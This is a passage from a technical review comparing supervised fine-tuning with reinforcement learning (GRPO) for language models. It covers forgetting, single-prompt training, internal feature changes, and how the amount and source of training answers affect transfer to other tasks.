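| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

The model trained on hard problems learned the task as well as the one trained on medium problems, but its accuracy on artistic renditions fell by 14 points. The starting model could already recognize many of these images, so the drop is again a loss of ability. The effect was much weaker in a second task, locating objects from a description, where training on hard problems changed the 7B model's scores on unfamiliar data by no more than a point. Lu and colleagues also report that SFT without the hard problems beat GRPO on unfamiliar data.

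The selection of problems and the KL divergence may be two ways of describing the same process. As in the earlier example of flawed answers, training a model to always give an answer that it previously gave 1% of the time produces a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, compared with 0.7 nats for an answer that it already gave half the time. GRPO avoids the largest changes because it ignores problems that the model always fails.

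### Training on a single prompt

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a different Wang and co-workers observed that a language model can benefit from reinforcement learning on a single training example without severe overfitting.

In terms of the two layers of sampling, this is one context with unlimited episodes. The theory of the outer layer gives no guarantee for a sample of one, so something else must explain the result. Part of the explanation may be that GRPO stops by itself once the model nearly always solves the problem, because most groups then contain only right answers and produce no gradient. The model can also reach the answer in any way the checker accepts. SFT on a single written answer would keep raising that answer's probability until the model reproduced it word for word.

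One prompt can hardly teach a model much new mathematics, so any improvement on other problems probably comes from better use of what the model already knew. Single-prompt training would then be evidence that a small adjustment can transfer to other problems, rather than that the model learned new material.

### Changes inside the network

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models on the same data with either SFT or reinforcement learning, then compared the models' internal activations. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 40.0% to 69.2% with SFT and to 71.4% with reinforcement learning. Its score on a test of everyday knowledge fell from 77.6% to 30.1% with SFT but only to 76.1% with reinforcement learning.

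The researchers compared the models using a sparse crosscoder, a network that learns one list of features from which it can reconstruct the activations of several models at once. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, training added it. With either training method, most features were shared by the models before and after training. But SFT quickly added many specialized features, which then stayed the same, while reinforcement learning changed features more moderately and kept adjusting them.

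The researchers then took questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained by reinforcement learning got right. They looked for features that, in every task, were more active in the trained model on these questions. Switching these features off made the trained model significantly worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved it, even on unseen tasks.

These interventions are stronger evidence about transfer than a correlation, because the researchers changed the features and observed the effect. They don't explain why reinforcement learning strengthens these particular features. The overall size of the internal change is also a weak explanation of forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, it accounted for only 52–55% of the variation in forgetting, against 96% for the KL divergence of the outputs.

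Some of the improvement may also come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected format. The smaller base model in Shi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B, scored 20.1% on the everyday-knowledge test, about what guessing among five options would give, and reinforcement learning raised this to 50.5%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have taught the model so many everyday facts.

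### Did SFT get the right data?

Two papers argue that SFT failed in earlier comparisons because of its data and training schedule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The Sokoban models learned to answer "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt required other symbols, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the SFT models' scores usually fell to near zero.

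To find out whether the models had forgotten how to play, the researchers built a fake test in which they told the models to answer with numbers but accepted only the old words. The Sokoban models did almost as well on this test as on the training task, so they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instructions. The instructions had never changed during training, so a model could succeed without reading them, much as the CoinRun agent could succeed without looking for the coin.

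The remedy, as with the coin, is to vary what had been constant. Lin and colleagues gave the four moves random names in every training example and used several values for the picture cards. SFT models then followed new instructions much better, and their performance on the original task changed little. This undercuts the part of Chu and colleagues' result based on tests with changed rules, but it doesn't apply to their tests in new cities.

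Varied instructions did not help with harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards instead of four. For those, SFT needed examples with written-out reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. However, the written reasoning came from a model the researchers had already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore show that SFT can pass on such reasoning once another method has produced it.

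Ren and colleagues instead took their examples from a larger general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model showed the usual pattern: it was better at mathematics but had improved little or not at all elsewhere. Over eight passes, scores on several other kinds of task fell, then rose above their starting level. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%. A comparison that stops after one pass can therefore miss transfer that appears later.

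The quality of the answers was crucial. Training on a different set of mathematics solutions, which were of lower quality and lacked long reasoning, reduced the programming score to 20.4%. Training on long reasoning about a simple arithmetic game raised it to 43.8%, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking carry over. Smaller models gained little from the same examples and tended to copy only their length.

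These experiments also weaken the case for fresh data. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science test, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. This suggests that repeating fixed answers can help transfer when the reasoning in them is hard to learn. But the same training made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, so they did not retain all of their earlier behavior. Ren and colleagues' results show that SFT can transfer widely, but not whether it transfers better than reinforcement learning.

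### Matching the number of answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make that comparison directly in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They noticed that earlier studies gave both methods the same prompts but not the same answers. In their own set-up, GRPO trains on eight answers to each prompt, while SFT normally trains on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics tests and twelve general reasoning tests. Reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general score from 33.8 to 43.8.

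The SFT answers came either from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or from the model that reinforcement learning had just produced. With one correct answer per prompt, SFT did about as well in mathematics but worse in general reasoning. Answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning transferred better than those from the stronger model. The researchers then changed the size of the SFT set:

| SFT data set | Number of answers | General reasoning, compared with reinforcement learning |
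|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per prompt | about 15,000 | Clearly worse |
| One correct answer for each prompt that was solved during reinforcement learning | about 10,000 | Worse, but better than with 15,000 |
| As many correct answers as reinforcement learning saw | about 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many answers in total, right and wrong | about 138,000 | About equal |

The set of 10,000 did better than the set of 15,000, which supports Lu and colleagues' view that problems beyond the model's reach do harm. In the largest set, about 98,000 answers, or 71%, have a wrong final result, yet adding them helped, probably because they still contain useful steps. The researchers also sorted the solutions by mathematical method and found that larger sets cover more of the rare methods. As the set grew, the model also used these methods more often in its solutions to general problems.

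SFT did best on a mixture of 138,000 answers, 90% from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and it beat reinforcement learning in general reasoning. This is good evidence that imitating a fixed set doesn't inherently lead to memorization. But it doesn't show that a developer can do without reinforcement learning, because most of the answers contain the results of the first model's trial and error. The SFT run also takes compute beyond what was needed to train that model and generate the answers.

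Three of the twelve general-reasoning tests account for about 7.9 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2. It scored 45.7 after reinforcement learning and 1.1 after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per prompt. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10. The SFT model probably scored so far below that because the test program could not find an answer in most of its outputs. Some of what Hou and colleagues measure as transfer may therefore be the ability to finish with an answer in the expected form.

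### SFT on the model's own answers

If fresh answers are what matters, a developer can keep the simple SFT objective and train on the current model's samples instead of a fixed set. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) arrive at this method by simplifying GRPO. They remove the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, and reward only correct answers below a length limit. This reduces GRPO to SFT on the current model's own short, correct answers.

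They applied this to a model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote very long solutions to mathematics problems. The average length fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. For a model with seven billion weights, length fell by 70% and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%. Training needed about half the memory of the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. All the tests were in mathematics, so the result shows that a model can learn to be brief without losing accuracy on the trained subject, but not whether this transfers to other subjects.

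When no checker is available, developers can try to make a fixed data set resemble the model's own writing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, score each token by

φ = log p + H,

where p is the model's probability for the recorded token and H is the entropy of its prediction, a measure of how undecided it is. Suppose a recorded token has a probability of 0.01. If the model was torn between 100 equally likely tokens, H is 4.6 and φ is 0, so the token is nothing unusual. If the model was nearly sure of another token, H might be 0.1 and φ is −4.5, a sign that somebody else wrote the text. The method gives such tokens almost no weight. A companion method has the model rewrite the recorded answers in its own style, with the original answer as a hint. Zhang and colleagues report better generalization than with two common methods that learn from fixed pairs of good and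 bad answers.

When every attempt at a prompt fails, neither reinforcement learning nor SFT on the model's own correct answers has a correct answer to learn from, so entirely new skills may still require answers from elsewhere. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes training programs that use SFT for prompts on which every attempt fails and reinforcement learning for those the model can sometimes solve. This helps with learning, but it assigns to SFT the same kind of hard problems that did the most damage to existing abilities in Lu and colleagues' image experiments.
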